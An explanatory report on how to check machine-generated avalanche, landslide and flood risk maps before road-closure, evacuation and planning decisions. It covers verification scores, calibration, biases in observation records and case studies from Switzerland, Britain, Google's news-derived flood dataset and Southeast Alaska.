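# Checking machine-generated risk maps before public safety and transport decisions

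## What a risk map claims and which decisions rest on it

A risk map gives each place in a region a level of danger or expected harm from a natural process such as an avalanche, a landslide, a flood or a wildfire. Experts have long drawn these maps slope by slope from old records and field visits, and they still do for many settled valleys. Computers now produce them for whole regions at once by simulating the physical process, learning from past cases, or both. Road agencies, planners and emergency services use the maps to decide whether to close roads, order evacuations or refuse building permits, and where to send inspection crews. Whether a map is good enough for any of these decisions depends first on what it claims, which differs considerably among the kinds in common use.

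### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

Many maps called "risk maps" show only one ingredient of risk. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference page from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, distinguishes hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process that may cause death, injury or damage. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and roads where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more likely to suffer harm when the hazard reaches them. Risk combines all three, and UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) expresses it as the probability of a loss over a given period.

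In this invented example, a road crosses an avalanche path. An avalanche reaches the road once in ten years on average (the hazard). A car with one occupant is in the path 2% of the time (the exposure). One occupant in four dies when an avalanche hits the car (the vulnerability). Multiplying 0.1 by 0.02 by 0.25 gives 0.0005 deaths a year, or one death every 2,000 years on average. While a stuck truck holds a line of traffic under the path, there is always a car in it, so the exposure rises fiftyfold and the risk rises at least as much. If the agency closes the road for the winter, the risk to drivers falls to zero. A map of the hazard alone would look the same in all three cases, because the hazard does not change.

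### Four kinds of map

Landslide maps range from simple plots of old slides to maps of probabilities that take in rainfall, slope angle, soil and earthquake shaking, according to *What is a landslide hazard map?* from the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS). A susceptibility map falls between these. It ranks places by how prone they are to landslides, without giving a date or a frequency. USGS's *U.S. Landslide Inventory and Susceptibility Map* does this for the United States at a resolution of 90 metres. In *Parsimonious high-resolution landslide susceptibility modeling at continental scales*, Mirus, Belair and colleagues (2024), who made the map, say that a landslide is possible in any cell with susceptible terrain, and that the cells where such terrain is most concentrated contain most of the observed slides. The model does not explicitly account for debris that travels far, so a house on flat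 ground below a steep slope may be in more danger than its cell shows.

A hazard indication map is an automated, large-area map of where an extreme event could reach. In *Automated Avalanche Hazard Indication for Southeast Alaska*, Fischer, Wolken and colleagues describe theirs as rough estimates of the largest area that an extreme avalanche would affect, usually with no information about how hard the snow would hit. Without that information, an indication map is little help to an engineer who needs to know whether a wall would survive. Experts make more detailed hazard maps for individual avalanche tracks by combining historical records, fieldwork, terrain, forest, snow climate and modelling.

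Some maps give each zone a return period, a term that people often misunderstand. A return period is the average number of years between events of at least a given size at one place. A 300-year avalanche has a 1 in 300 chance each year, and two can come in successive winters. If T is the return period and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For a house in the path of a 300-year avalanche, the chance is about 15% over 50 years and about 63% over 300 years. Because a return period applies to one place, a road that crosses a hundred such paths will have a 300-year avalanche on one of them about every three years on average. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which a changing climate makes doubtful.

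A danger forecast covers a whole region for one day. According to *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* by Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025), public avalanche forecasts use five levels, from 1 (low) to 5 (very high), to summarise how likely avalanches are to release and how large they may be. A region can be at level 3 even if most of its slopes do not avalanche that day. Observing an avalanche, or none, on one slope is therefore not enough to show whether the forecast was right.

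### How a computer makes one

Simulation starts from terrain and physics. For an avalanche map like the Alaskan one, software takes a digital elevation model, a map of forest and an estimate of the heaviest three-day snowfall. It uses steepness, curvature, roughness and the absence of protective forest to identify slopes that could release snow. The snowfall estimate sets the depth of the slab that breaks away. A flow model then simulates each avalanche's path downhill, and the map marks the ground the avalanches reach as the hazard area.

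Machine learning starts from past cases. The Swiss danger-level model, one of the models that Techel and colleagues examined, is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its developers trained it on past danger levels paired with the weather and simulated snow layers of the time, so the system combines machine learning with a physical simulation of the snowpack. The model makes predictions at weather stations, and interpolation fills in the map between them. According to Sciena's *AI*, an article on a Swiss science-news site, the developers had twenty years of training data but still struggled to get good accuracy for level 4 because it had occurred so rarely.

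A simulation can run for a valley where nobody has ever recorded an avalanche, but a learned model needs recorded outcomes to train on. Checkers cannot then use those same records as an independent test of the model.

### What an error costs

A risk map can be wrong in two ways. A miss is an event or hazard in a place the map had marked as safe. A false alarm is a warning that no event followed, or a high-risk label on a place where no hazard was found. The two errors rarely have equally serious consequences, and how they compare depends on the decision.

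If a road agency fails to anticipate an avalanche, it may hit cars, while a needless closure sends drivers on a detour and loses the valley a day's trade. A missed evacuation leaves people at home when the flood or fire arrives, while a needless one puts them in a shelter for a night and perhaps makes them less willing to leave the next time. A house built in a hazardous place that was mapped as safe stays there for decades, and a false alarm can take away much of the value of someone's land. Planners can reduce the harm from false alarms by using the map only to decide where a builder must pay for a detailed site study. An inspection crew loses only a day to a false alarm, but it could have spent that day on a slope that is really failing.

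Let p be the probability of an event, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting always costs C and waiting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L. Suppose closing a road for a day costs $20,000 and an avalanche onto the open road would cost $2 million. The agency should then close the road at any probability above 1%. If inspecting a slope costs $1,000 and catching a failure in time saves $20,000, the threshold for inspection is 5%. So if the same map gives a 3% chance of each event, the agency should close the road but not send the inspection crew.

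For this reason, deliberate over-warning can be sensible. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), gives the example of fog at airports, where a missed event is so serious that many false alarms may be acceptable. However, *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014), a manual from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), notes that although forecasters can reduce misses simply by enlarging the warning area, relief agencies may then not know where to send their people.

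### Counting hits and misses

The standard way to score yes-or-no warnings is with a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example for a mountain road over 200 winter days.

| | Avalanche reached the road | No avalanche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 (hits) | 12 (false alarms) | 20 |
| No warning | 2 (misses) | 178 (correct negatives) | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by an event (12 of 20, or 60%). Overall accuracy is the share of all days on which the system was right (8 + 178 of 200, or 93%).

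That last number is nearly worthless, because an agency that never issued a warning would have been right on 190 of the 200 days, an accuracy of 95%, and would have missed every avalanche. The same problem arose in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes in the United States and claimed an accuracy of more than 95%. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. In the counts that JWGFVR reproduces, Finley had 28 hits, 23 misses and 72 false alarms among 2,803 forecasts. He caught a little over half of the tornadoes, which the accuracy figure does not show.

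The hit rate also has a weakness, because adding warnings can never lower it. USGS reports that the American landslide map misses fewer than 1% of recorded landslides and marks nearly 44% of the country as potentially subject to them. These figures have to be read together, since a map that shaded the whole country would miss no landslides at all. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the user. The map may suit a planner deciding where to ask for a site study, but a crew with ten days for inspections needs the finer classes within the shaded area.

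The false-alarm *rate* is easily confused with the false-alarm *ratio*. The rate is the share of quiet days that had a warning, here 12 of 190, or about 6%. The ratio is based on the same 12 false alarms but is 60%, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the system.

### Discrimination and calibration

Many maps give a score or a probability, and the user chooses the level at which to act. Discrimination is how well the scores separate places or days with events from those without. WMO works through a real case from Madagascar, where forecasters had graded the risk of more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours as low, medium or high. There were 211 cases, and the heavy rain came in 50 of them. Its counts give these results for three possible rules:

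| Warn when the risk is | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| low or above | 70% | 21% | 49% |
| medium or above | 62% | 11% | 37% |
| high | 26% | 2% | 24% |

A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more storms. Under each rule the hit rate stays above the false-alarm rate, so the grades carry information. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 0.5 for a map with no skill and 1 for a perfect map.

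Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Meteorologists usually call it reliability. Forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are well calibrated if rain follows 30% of them, and too low if it follows 40%. Checking calibration requires many forecasts at each stated probability, because a single outcome only shows whether the event happened.

A map can rank places correctly without being well calibrated, or be well calibrated without ranking them usefully. Dividing every probability on a well-calibrated map by ten does not change the ranking of places, so the ROC curve stays the same. But an agency that closes its road at 1% would then leave it open on days when the true chance was 5%. If 1% of slopes fail each year, a map that gives every slope 1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone choose which slope to visit.

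Different kinds of map therefore need different tests. A susceptibility map only ranks locations, so it should be tested on discrimination, and a user who reads its classes as probabilities is adding a claim its makers did not make. A return period is a probability, so calibration applies to it in full. A hazard indication map draws a boundary for an extreme event, so an ordinary winter in which no avalanche comes near that boundary is weak evidence for or against the map.

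### Verification and validation

Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with observations "verification", while modellers in other fields often call it "validation". Warner (2012), in *Verification methods*, treats the two words as synonyms and reports that many prefer "verification" because "valid" suggests a yes or no answer, when quality is a matter of degree. Wilson, in *Is there a difference between "verification" and "validation"?*, writes that verification compares the forecast with what was observed, while validation is more about whether the method works as intended.

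Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, object to both "verification" and "validation". They argue that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which nobody can do for a model of an open natural system whose inputs are only partly known. A faulty model can fit the data because two of its errors cancel. Agreement with observations confirms a model only in part, though more observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model is sound. This seems right, and is a reason to read "verified" as "compared with observations" rather than "proved". This report uses "verification" and "check" in that sense, and "validation" only where a source uses it. Oreskes and colleagues also use "calibration" as modellers do, to mean adjusting a model until it fits the data. "Tuning" is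 a better name for that, since a tuned model may still give probabilities that are far too high or too low.

These scores all require observations, and most places on a regional map have none. WMO says that nobody can verify a weather warning where the warning area has no reporting station. Southeast Alaska, for example, covers 91,000 square kilometres but has few weather stations, and only a few places there have detailed avalanche maps. Suppose a map covers 10,000 slopes and surveyors have visited 40 of them. The two-by-two table counts only those 40. The road agency may have to decide about any of the other 9,960, for which it has only the map's label.

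## The observations used as evidence, and what they leave out

Surveyors visit few slopes, so most checks of a regional map rely on records such as lists of old landslides, gauge readings, insurance claims and satellite images, often collected for other purposes. Each kind of record covers some places and events much better than others, and these gaps affect any score calculated from it.

### Inventories and observer reports

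An inventory is a list of past events with their places and, where known, their dates. The main one for British landslides is the British Geological Survey (BGS) National Landslide Database, with more than 18,000 records. Its compilers draw on maps, journal articles and site investigations, and for modern events mainly on news reports, social media and fieldwork, according to Medici, Novellino and colleagues in *Machine learning and clustering for supporting the identification of active landslides*. Each landslide is recorded as a single point, usually where the ground broke away, so the database does not show how far the debris ran. For most entries, nobody knows whether the slide is still moving. England has 72% of the records and Scotland 13%, fewer than Scotland's terrain and geology would suggest. Medici and colleagues say the database inevitably leans towards populated areas.

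The way people search also affects what they find. Matougui, Daksi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling urban and non-urban landslides for susceptibility mapping in transitional landscapes*, mapped 184 landslides around Constantine in Algeria. They searched built-up areas mainly on foot, but elsewhere they relied mainly on remote sensing and visited only some of the sites. They found 123 landslides in built-up areas, the smallest covering 6 square metres, and 61 elsewhere, the smallest covering 58 square metres. The search method probably explains part of this difference in size, because a slide of 6 square metres that is easy to find on foot can easily be missed in an image, though slides in built-up areas may also be smaller. The survey ran from June to December 2024, but those dates don't show when the slides happened.

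Observer reports usually have better dates. In Switzerland, about 80 observers and members of local avalanche commissions report every day on the avalanches in their areas, as Techel and colleagues describe. A report gives the location (generally the top of the slope where the snow broke away), an estimated time, the size on a five-step scale, whether the snow was wet or dry, and what set it off. Members of the public also send in reports, and SLF, the Swiss institute that issues the avalanche forecast, made this easier in its White Risk app. Its *New to White Risk* (2025) states that the reports help the warning service verify its forecasts.

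Both groups can report only what they see. *Autoencoder-based feature extraction for the automatic detection of snow avalanches* (Simeon, Pérez-Guillén and colleagues, 2025) notes that avalanche activity is particularly high during snowstorms, when visibility is poor. The records are therefore least complete on the days that matter most for checking a forecast.

### Gauges, high-water marks and claims

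A river gauge measures stage, the height of the water above a fixed zero, at a known point and at known times. Converting stage to discharge, the volume of water passing each second, requires a rating curve, which comes from separate measurements. The flood model for the Italian city of Forlì in *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) uses stage alone. Its developers filled long gaps in the records of their main gauges by following the shape of the readings at gauges upstream, so a series that looks continuous may contain values that nobody measured. A gauge also cannot show which streets flooded. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) note in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that flash floods often happen far from any gauge.

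High-water marks are traces, such as mud lines, that surveyors measure after a flood. They show the peak water level at a point, but usually not when the water reached it. *ALTIS* (2026), a study of satellite damage mapping after Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, had 47 surveyed marks for all of Harris County, which includes most of Houston. These marks are few, but they do not depend on any model's assumptions.

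The same study used claims from the American national flood insurance programme, including the sum paid for damage to each building. A claim is good evidence that water reached a building, but the payment measures damage rather than depth. Flooded fields and uninsured houses produce no claims. A correct prediction of deep water in a district with few policies would therefore appear to be a false alarm.

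### Images from above

Aerial and satellite images can show the whole outline of a flood or a landslide scar, which no gauge or observer can do. However, each image shows one moment, and a flash flood can rise and drain away between two satellite passes. Cloud can also hide the ground. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) used images of a flood in Myanmar in which cloud covered 32% of the area and cloud shadow another 8%. For a flood in the United Arab Emirates, both figures were zero.

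People who build test collections prefer clear images. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026) contains careful, hand-drawn outlines of the water in images of 14 urban floods. Its makers chose the floods from news coverage and checked each scene for cloud and visible water before including it. The collection therefore covers only floods that made the news and that a satellite could photograph. A method that does well on these floods may do worse on an unreported flood under thick cloud.

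Published flood boundaries often combine several sources and differ greatly in precision. The American emergency agency FEMA revised its Hurricane Harvey boundary against aerial surveys. *ALTIS* used that boundary as its reference because cloud had degraded the flood outlines from ordinary satellite images. The Dartmouth Flood Observatory's archive of large floods combines news and government reports into polygons that show the affected areas only roughly, according to *Neighborhood Deprivation Shapes Post-Flood Population Losses in Pune and Bandung* (2026). A house inside one of these polygons may have stayed dry, so a map that marked it as safe is not necessarily wrong.

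### Why a missing record is not a missing event

An event enters the record only if someone or something detects it and someone then reports it. Both are likely near a road, because drivers notice debris and a maintenance crew has to clear it. On a remote slope, plants may cover a landslide's scar before anyone passes. Techel and colleagues note that people rarely report the absence of avalanches, and that an avalanche may have occurred even if nobody observed one. The "no avalanche" column of a two-by-two table therefore often counts cases where no avalanche was recorded, whether or not one occurred.

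An invented example shows how much this can matter. A district has 2,000 slopes, half near roads and half remote. Over ten years, 100 slopes fail in each half, so slopes near roads are no more dangerous than remote ones. Observers record 80 of the slides near roads and 20 of the remote ones, so the inventory contains 100 of the 200 slides. One map shades all the slopes near roads and no others. Another shades 1,000 steep slopes, half of them near roads, and these include 70 of the 100 slides that occurred in each half.

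| Map | Real slides on shaded slopes | Recorded slides on shaded slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to roads | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Steepness | 140 of 200 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Both maps shade half of the slopes, so chance alone would give a hit rate of 50%. The road map has no skill, yet it scores ten points higher than the steepness map when both are tested against the inventory. Of the 1,000 slopes the steepness map shades, 140 failed, but the inventory records only 70 of those failures. The other 70 are wrongly counted as false alarms, which raises the total from 860 to 930.

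A model trained on this inventory would reproduce the same error. It would give slopes near roads an 8% chance of failing in ten years and remote slopes a 2% chance. It would look perfectly calibrated when checked against the records, although the true chance is 10% everywhere.

The counts are easy to correct if the recording rates are known. Dividing the 80 roadside records by 0.8 and the 20 remote ones by 0.2 gives 100 slides in each half again. But nobody knows the rates, and finding them requires searching some remote slopes as thoroughly as the roadside ones.

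Clustering near roads and buildings can also reflect real causes rather than reporting bias. Matougui and colleagues attribute some landslides on gentle urban slopes to excavation and badly managed drainage. Removing distance to roads from a landslide model may therefore discard a real cause, but keeping it may preserve reporting bias. A modeller cannot tell which is happening from the inventory alone.

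### Radar screening of British slopes

Satellites pass over remote slopes as well as towns, so their measurements could fill some of these gaps. One technique, interferometric radar (InSAR), compares radar images from repeated passes and can detect ground movement of a few millimetres a year. Medici and colleagues used it to screen 336,557 slopes across Great Britain, using 100-metre grid movement data from the European Ground Motion Service.

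Their method combines machine learning with fixed rules. A clustering algorithm first discarded isolated or inconsistent points, which cut the data from about 6.5 million points to 3.8 million for each direction of movement. Another program then identified groups of at least three points moving faster than 2.5 mm a year. The team kept the groups on slopes steeper than 5 degrees where the east-west movement was consistent with sliding downhill, and excluded peat bogs, which rise and sink for other reasons. A slope counted as a landslide slope if moving ground covered more than 30% of it. If the share was between 10% and 30%, the ground also had to be moving at 5 mm a year on average or 10 mm a year at its fastest.

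BGS's *Artificial intelligence helps scientists identify 3000 moving slopes potentially at risk* (2025) reports that about 3,000 slopes moved consistently by more than 2.5 mm a year between 2018 and 2022, affecting about 14,000 km of road and 360 km of railway. BGS says that not all of these slopes are linked to landslides and presents them as places to study further.

This screening has no measured error rate. Medici and colleagues had no ground data to validate it, so they checked it against well-known landslides instead. At Blaina, Snake Pass and New Tredegar, the radar method and the national database both indicated a landslide. This is mildly reassuring, but three known landslides cannot show how often the method flags a stable slope. The team had also tuned its thresholds against well-known landslides, so success at such sites was to be expected.

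The radar results and the national database disagree on 5% of the slopes, or roughly 17,000. A slope with a recorded slide but no movement may hold an old landslide that has come to rest. A moving slope with no record may be an undiscovered landslide, or it may be moving for another reason. The 5% is therefore not an error rate, and most of these cases can be settled only by visiting the slope.

InSAR works for slow landslides that were active in the survey years, but it is poorly suited to the rockfalls of the Scottish Highlands. A slope that showed no movement on radar could still fail suddenly in the next storm. The screening is therefore much better evidence that a slope is moving than that it is safe.

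### Avalanches detected from ground vibrations

Avalanches shake the ground, and buried seismometers can detect this at night and in storms. Simeon and colleagues used five sensors in a valley above Davos, covering a radius of about 3 km. They catalogued 84 avalanches and 828 other signals, such as earthquakes and aircraft, from two winters, then trained random-forest classifiers to tell the avalanches from the rest.

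A radar and automatic cameras at the site confirmed only 31 of the 84 avalanches. For the other 53, the label depends mainly on how three experts read the same vibrations that the computer had to classify. Each expert rated a signal 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team labelled it an avalanche if the ratings added up to at least 2. The experts agreed on the avalanche signals only 58% of the time on average. The team also accepts that some small avalanches may be among the "other" signals.

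The three classifiers found between 67% and 71% of the avalanche signals in data set aside for testing, and the paper describes the number of false alarms as relatively high. Swissinfo has since reported that the Swiss system can automatically detect more than 90% of avalanches. That figure may refer to a newer version or another site, but only the lower figures come from a published test.

Over a whole winter, such a detector could produce more false detections than real ones, even with a low false-alarm rate, because avalanches would be far rarer in a continuous recording than in the team's catalogue. The team looked for signals mainly in periods of known avalanche activity, and avalanches make up 9% of its catalogue. Simeon and colleagues cite a 2012 study whose best classifier was right 93% of the time and found 90% of the avalanches, but only 13% of its avalanche detections were real.

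Radar can confirm avalanches more directly, but only on the slopes in its view. At the Davos site, it covered about 4 square kilometres. A longer-range radar with AI support at Evolène, also in Switzerland, already helps local forecasters. However, St Pierre Ostrander, Stitelmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial intelligence supported extended range Doppler radar* that its detection accuracy could still improve.

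### Floods extracted from news reports

Language models have made it possible to build inventories from millions of news articles. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google dataset of 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries, going back to 2000. The system translates articles from 80 languages into English. Google's language model Gemini then separates reports of real floods from warnings and policy news, works out the date meant by a phrase such as "last Tuesday", and extracts place names. The system matches these names to areas on a map.

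When the team checked records by hand, 60% were accurate in both place and time. The team judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for instance because they had the right district or fell within a day of the flood's peak. An abstract by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *Groundsource*, gives about 800,000 events with an estimated precision (the share of records that are correct) of 75%. The two sets of figures probably describe different versions of the dataset, so anyone who uses it as evidence should check which version they have.

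Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy. The dataset contains between 85% and 100% of the severe floods since 2020 listed by a United Nations and European Commission alert system. But newspapers are most likely to cover severe floods, so this is weak evidence that the dataset would include a flooded underpass in a small town. According to the abstract, the dataset is biased towards recent years, populated places and well-covered areas. The number of recorded floods also rises as more news goes online, which readers could mistake for an increase in flooding.

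Other attempts to extract events from news have related limits. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026) compared several ways of selecting German news articles about real extreme events. The language model found almost all of them but had the lowest precision, so it also included the most articles that did not belong. Fu, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating a national urban flood dataset for China from news texts*, used machine learning to locate urban floods by county. This is finer than earlier provincial records but still far too coarse to test a map of individual streets.

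### How errors in the evidence change the score

Suppose a perfect avalanche forecast warns on exactly the 100 days in a long test period that have avalanches. The record comes from a detector that, much like the one at Davos, catches 70 of those days. It also reports avalanches on 30 days that had none (an invented number). Scored against this record, the forecast gets 70 hits, 30 misses and 30 false alarms, with all the errors coming from the detector. The forecast's hit rate is therefore 70% and its false-alarm ratio is 30%.

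Missing records make correct warnings look like false alarms. If half of all floods go unreported, a system whose warnings are right 80% of the time will appear to be right only 40% of the time. Its hit rate will stay about the same if the floods it catches are no more likely to be reported than the ones it misses. False records mostly lower the hit rate, because even a perfect map will fail to match floods that did not happen where or when the record puts them. Google measured the records' accuracy at 60%, so a perfect flood model would match only about 60% of them under a strict test of place and time, apart from chance matches.

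Missing records can make a flood model look less precise than it is. Zlydenko and Cohen scored warnings from Google's own flood model against the news dataset, then checked a random 100 alerts per continent by hand. Many of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods, so the model's true precision is higher than its score. By the same method, the American weather service's flash flood warnings had a precision of 44%, which they also consider an underestimate. *Social Sensing of Floods in the UK* (2017) detected floods from Twitter posts and had a similar problem. Some posts counted as false alarms, including one about a flooded motorway slip road, probably described real floods that were missing from the official records.

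An audit of alerts can correct the precision but not the hit rate, because a flood that the model missed and no newspaper reported will not be among the alerts. Zlydenko and Cohen took their hit rate from the alert system's list of severe floods, so it applies only to severe floods. They left out countries with fewer than ten listed events because the results would have been too noisy, and they could not estimate the model's accuracy well for many African countries.

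### Circular checks

In these cases the errors in the evidence are unrelated to the errors in the map, and they usually make a good map look worse. When the evidence and the map share the same errors, the map's score goes up instead. Google trained its flood model on news reports and also used news reports to test its precision, and one of the model's inputs is how urban an area is. If newspapers cover floods in cities more fully, the model may learn to predict where floods are reported as well as where they happen, and this would raise its precision score. Holding back some of the reports for testing does not remove the problem, because those reports have the same gaps.

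The same thing can happen when experts supply the evidence. The Swiss danger-level model was trained on forecasters' past danger levels, and the Swiss Data Science Center's *RAvaFcast* combines the model's output into warning regions in the format of the official bulletin. If forecasters have tended to rate the danger too high after heavy snowfall, the model will have learned to do so too, and its ratings will match theirs even on days when both are wrong. Strong agreement between the model and the bulletin shows that the model can reproduce forecasters' ratings, which is useful for drafting a bulletin. Checking whether avalanches were in fact more likely on the days rated more dangerous requires separate evidence.

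Disagreement between a model and the experts is no easier to interpret. Techel and colleagues note that it is often unclear which of them was wrong.

Once forecasters start using a model, the comparison becomes weaker still. According to Sciena, the Swiss forecasters use the same data and models as the computer, plus other information such as current observations. SLF describes the model as a second, independent opinion and says the warning service can reconsider its bulletin when the two differ greatly. This is sensible, but it means the published bulletin is no longer an independent test of the model. Suppose the model and the forecasters at first disagree on 20 days out of 100, and the forecasters then adopt the model's assessment on 8 of them. The model's agreement with the published bulletin rises from 80% to 88%, even if all eight changes were mistakes.

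An agency can avoid this last problem by recording its forecasters' judgments before they see the model's output. The forecasters still share some judgments with the training data, so Techel and colleagues scored the model and the human forecasts against recorded avalanches instead.

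## Comparing simulated avalanches with known sites in Alaska

Swiss observers record enough avalanches to score a forecast against them, but Southeast Alaska has no comparable record. Fischer and colleagues therefore compared the region's first systematic avalanche maps, published as a preprint in March 2026, mainly with expert studies of a few well-known sites. The maps come from physical simulation and fixed rules, not from a model trained on past avalanches.

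### From terrain to simulated avalanche

The team divided the region into squares 30 km across and simulated more than 3.5 million avalanches. They ran a frequent and a rare scenario, each under the climate of 1981–2010 and a projected climate for 2031–2060. They used the same steps to simulate every avalanche, and each step can introduce error.

The elevation model comes from radar and gives a height every 5 metres. The team coarsened it to 10 metres, which saves computing time and roughly imitates the way snow smooths the terrain. The coarser grid can also erase small features that affect where a slab breaks away.

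The forest map comes from satellite images and has cells 30 metres across. Only evergreen forest counts as protection. The team excluded deciduous forest, because here it is mostly alder with thin, flexible stems, and also excluded mixed forest. To match the elevation model, they split each forest cell into nine 10-metre cells with the same label, which adds no detail. If avalanches have cleared a 15-metre-wide strip through a spruce forest, the 30-metre cell may still be labelled evergreen, in which case all nine smaller cells are too.

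Snowfall is probably the least certain input. Southeast Alaska has few weather stations at the heights where avalanches start, so the team used a weather model that reconstructs past conditions on a 4 km grid. They took the heaviest three-day snowfall in the 30 years. Each grid cell covers 160,000 of the map's 10-metre cells, so the team smoothed the values and added about 9 cm of snow for every kilometre of elevation. This adjustment is small compared with the heaviest three-day falls around Juneau, which are typically 0.7 to 1.2 metres, so neighbouring slopes get nearly the same snow. The simulation doesn't account for wind, which can strip snow from one side of a ridge and pile it on the other.

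A program then outlines the release areas, the slopes where a slab could break away. These are usually larger in the rare scenario, although the snowfall comes from the same 30 years. The slab's thickness is d cos θ, where d is the snowfall and θ the angle of the slope, so a metre of snow on a 40-degree slope gives a slab 0.77 metres thick. If the snowfall estimate is 20% too low, the simulated slab is 20% too thin. At the border between two squares, the program sometimes drew very different release areas for the same slope, depending on which square it was processing.

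Finally, a flow model called RAMMS::LSHIM simulates each avalanche separately, using standard Swiss friction settings. In the model, forest slows avalanches from release areas of up to 25,000 square metres but not larger ones, because the team assumes those would destroy the trees. The map marks the ground where the snow is at least 25 cm deep and moving at 1 metre per second or more. The model covers only the dense flow of dry snow and leaves out powder clouds, wet snow and any snow that an avalanche picks up on its way.

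Around Juneau, these steps produced implausible avalanches on low-elevation slopes, where the forest is patchy and the land-cover map mislabels much of it. The team wrote a filter that removes an avalanche starting below 300 metres if at least 30% of its release area is deciduous or mixed forest, or if at least 30% of the ground it covers is evergreen or mixed forest.

These errors can remove real release areas from the map, as when land is wrongly labeled evergreen, or add false ones, as when the land-cover map misses forest. The size of the combined error is unknown because the team ran each scenario with only one set of inputs. A referee of the preprint by Fischer and colleagues asked for sample runs with the slab 20% thinner and 20% thicker, and with different forest thresholds. These runs would show how much the hazard boundary in each place depends on the assumed slab thickness and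 forest threshold.

### Agreement and disagreement at known sites

The most detailed comparison uses a 2022 study of Juneau by the engineering firm TetraTech, which covers 52 avalanche paths in a 7.4 by 2.5 km area, or about 0.02% of Southeast Alaska. The researchers also used a 2011 SLF study of two paths above Juneau (one at Behrends Avenue), a 2000 study of Valdez by the Alaska Mountain Safety Center, and satellite images of Cordova.

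| Site | Compared with | Result | Reason the team gives for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock Dump industrial area, Juneau | TetraTech study | Avalanches from high slopes largely match; the simulation adds some from low, treeless slopes | TetraTech considered only avalanches from high slopes |
| Behrends Avenue, Juneau | SLF study | Both show a serious hazard; the simulation gives the homes less protection from forest | Poor forest data, and uncertainty about how forest affects avalanches |
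| Snowslide Creek, Thane Road | Known avalanche path | Match | None needed |
| Valdez High School | Alaska Mountain Safety Center study | Both mark the school; simulated avalanches run somewhat farther | The method generally gives larger hazard areas |
| Bear Country Lodge, Cordova | Satellite image | Main path matches; narrow tracks beside it are missing | Forest cells too coarse, and some wrongly labelled evergreen |

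Valdez provides some of the best evidence because avalanches hit the school's gymnasium at least twice between 1978 and 2000, and those hits are known independently of any simulation. The match at Snowslide Creek is weaker evidence. The creek is a large, treeless gully system that locals already know as an avalanche path, so even a much cruder map would probably have marked it.

The simulation clearly missed the avalanche tracks at Cordova. The same error could occur anywhere in the region where a narrow track runs through evergreen forest, because the 30-metre cells may hide it. The satellite image happened to show the Cordova tracks, but the team did not search the whole region for others.

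At Behrends Avenue, the difference affects people's homes. Developers built houses there in the 1950s, below a path known to be dangerous since at least 1949, and a destructive avalanche followed in 1962. The 2011 study also used RAMMS::LSHIM, so the disagreement must come from the inputs or settings. A likely cause is the rule that forest has no effect on large avalanches, so the trees beside the path cannot steer one away from the houses in the simulation, however dense they are. Running the same program again cannot show whether real trees would do so, but evidence of how past avalanches behaved at the forest's edge might.

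Agreement between the maps is also weaker evidence because they share software. TetraTech used RAMMS::LSHIM as one of three flow models, so any flaw in the program could affect both its map and the new one. The risk is smaller because TetraTech adjusted the settings to local history and consulted nine local avalanche experts.

The low-slope filter has had an even easier test. Fischer and colleagues used these comparisons to refine their method as well as to validate it. They report that the filter removed simulated avalanches at four built-up places near downtown Juneau that are known to be safe and kept one at a place known to be hazardous. If they chose the filter's thresholds with such places in mind, this result shows only that the rules fit Juneau. Another referee asked what the team's "local knowledge" consisted of and whether it included observations. This matters because land with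 houses on it is not necessarily safe, as Behrends Avenue shows.

### Putting a number on the agreement

The preprint contains no score for any of these comparisons. It shows the two maps side by side with a description such as "largely matches". All three referees asked for some kind of additional numbers, and one called the validation "predominantly qualitative" and recommended major revision.

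The published maps are also not quite comparable. TetraTech's moderate zone includes ground that avalanches reach only once in 30 to 300 years, while the simulation map beside it for the Rock Dump shows the frequent scenario, which uses 30-year release areas. If a 30-year boundary on one map matched a 300-year boundary on the other, the maps would look the same but represent different hazards. The team calculated separate outlines for the impact pressures that TetraTech used, so a closer comparison should be possible.

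One score the referee suggested is intersection over union, the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one marks. It is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

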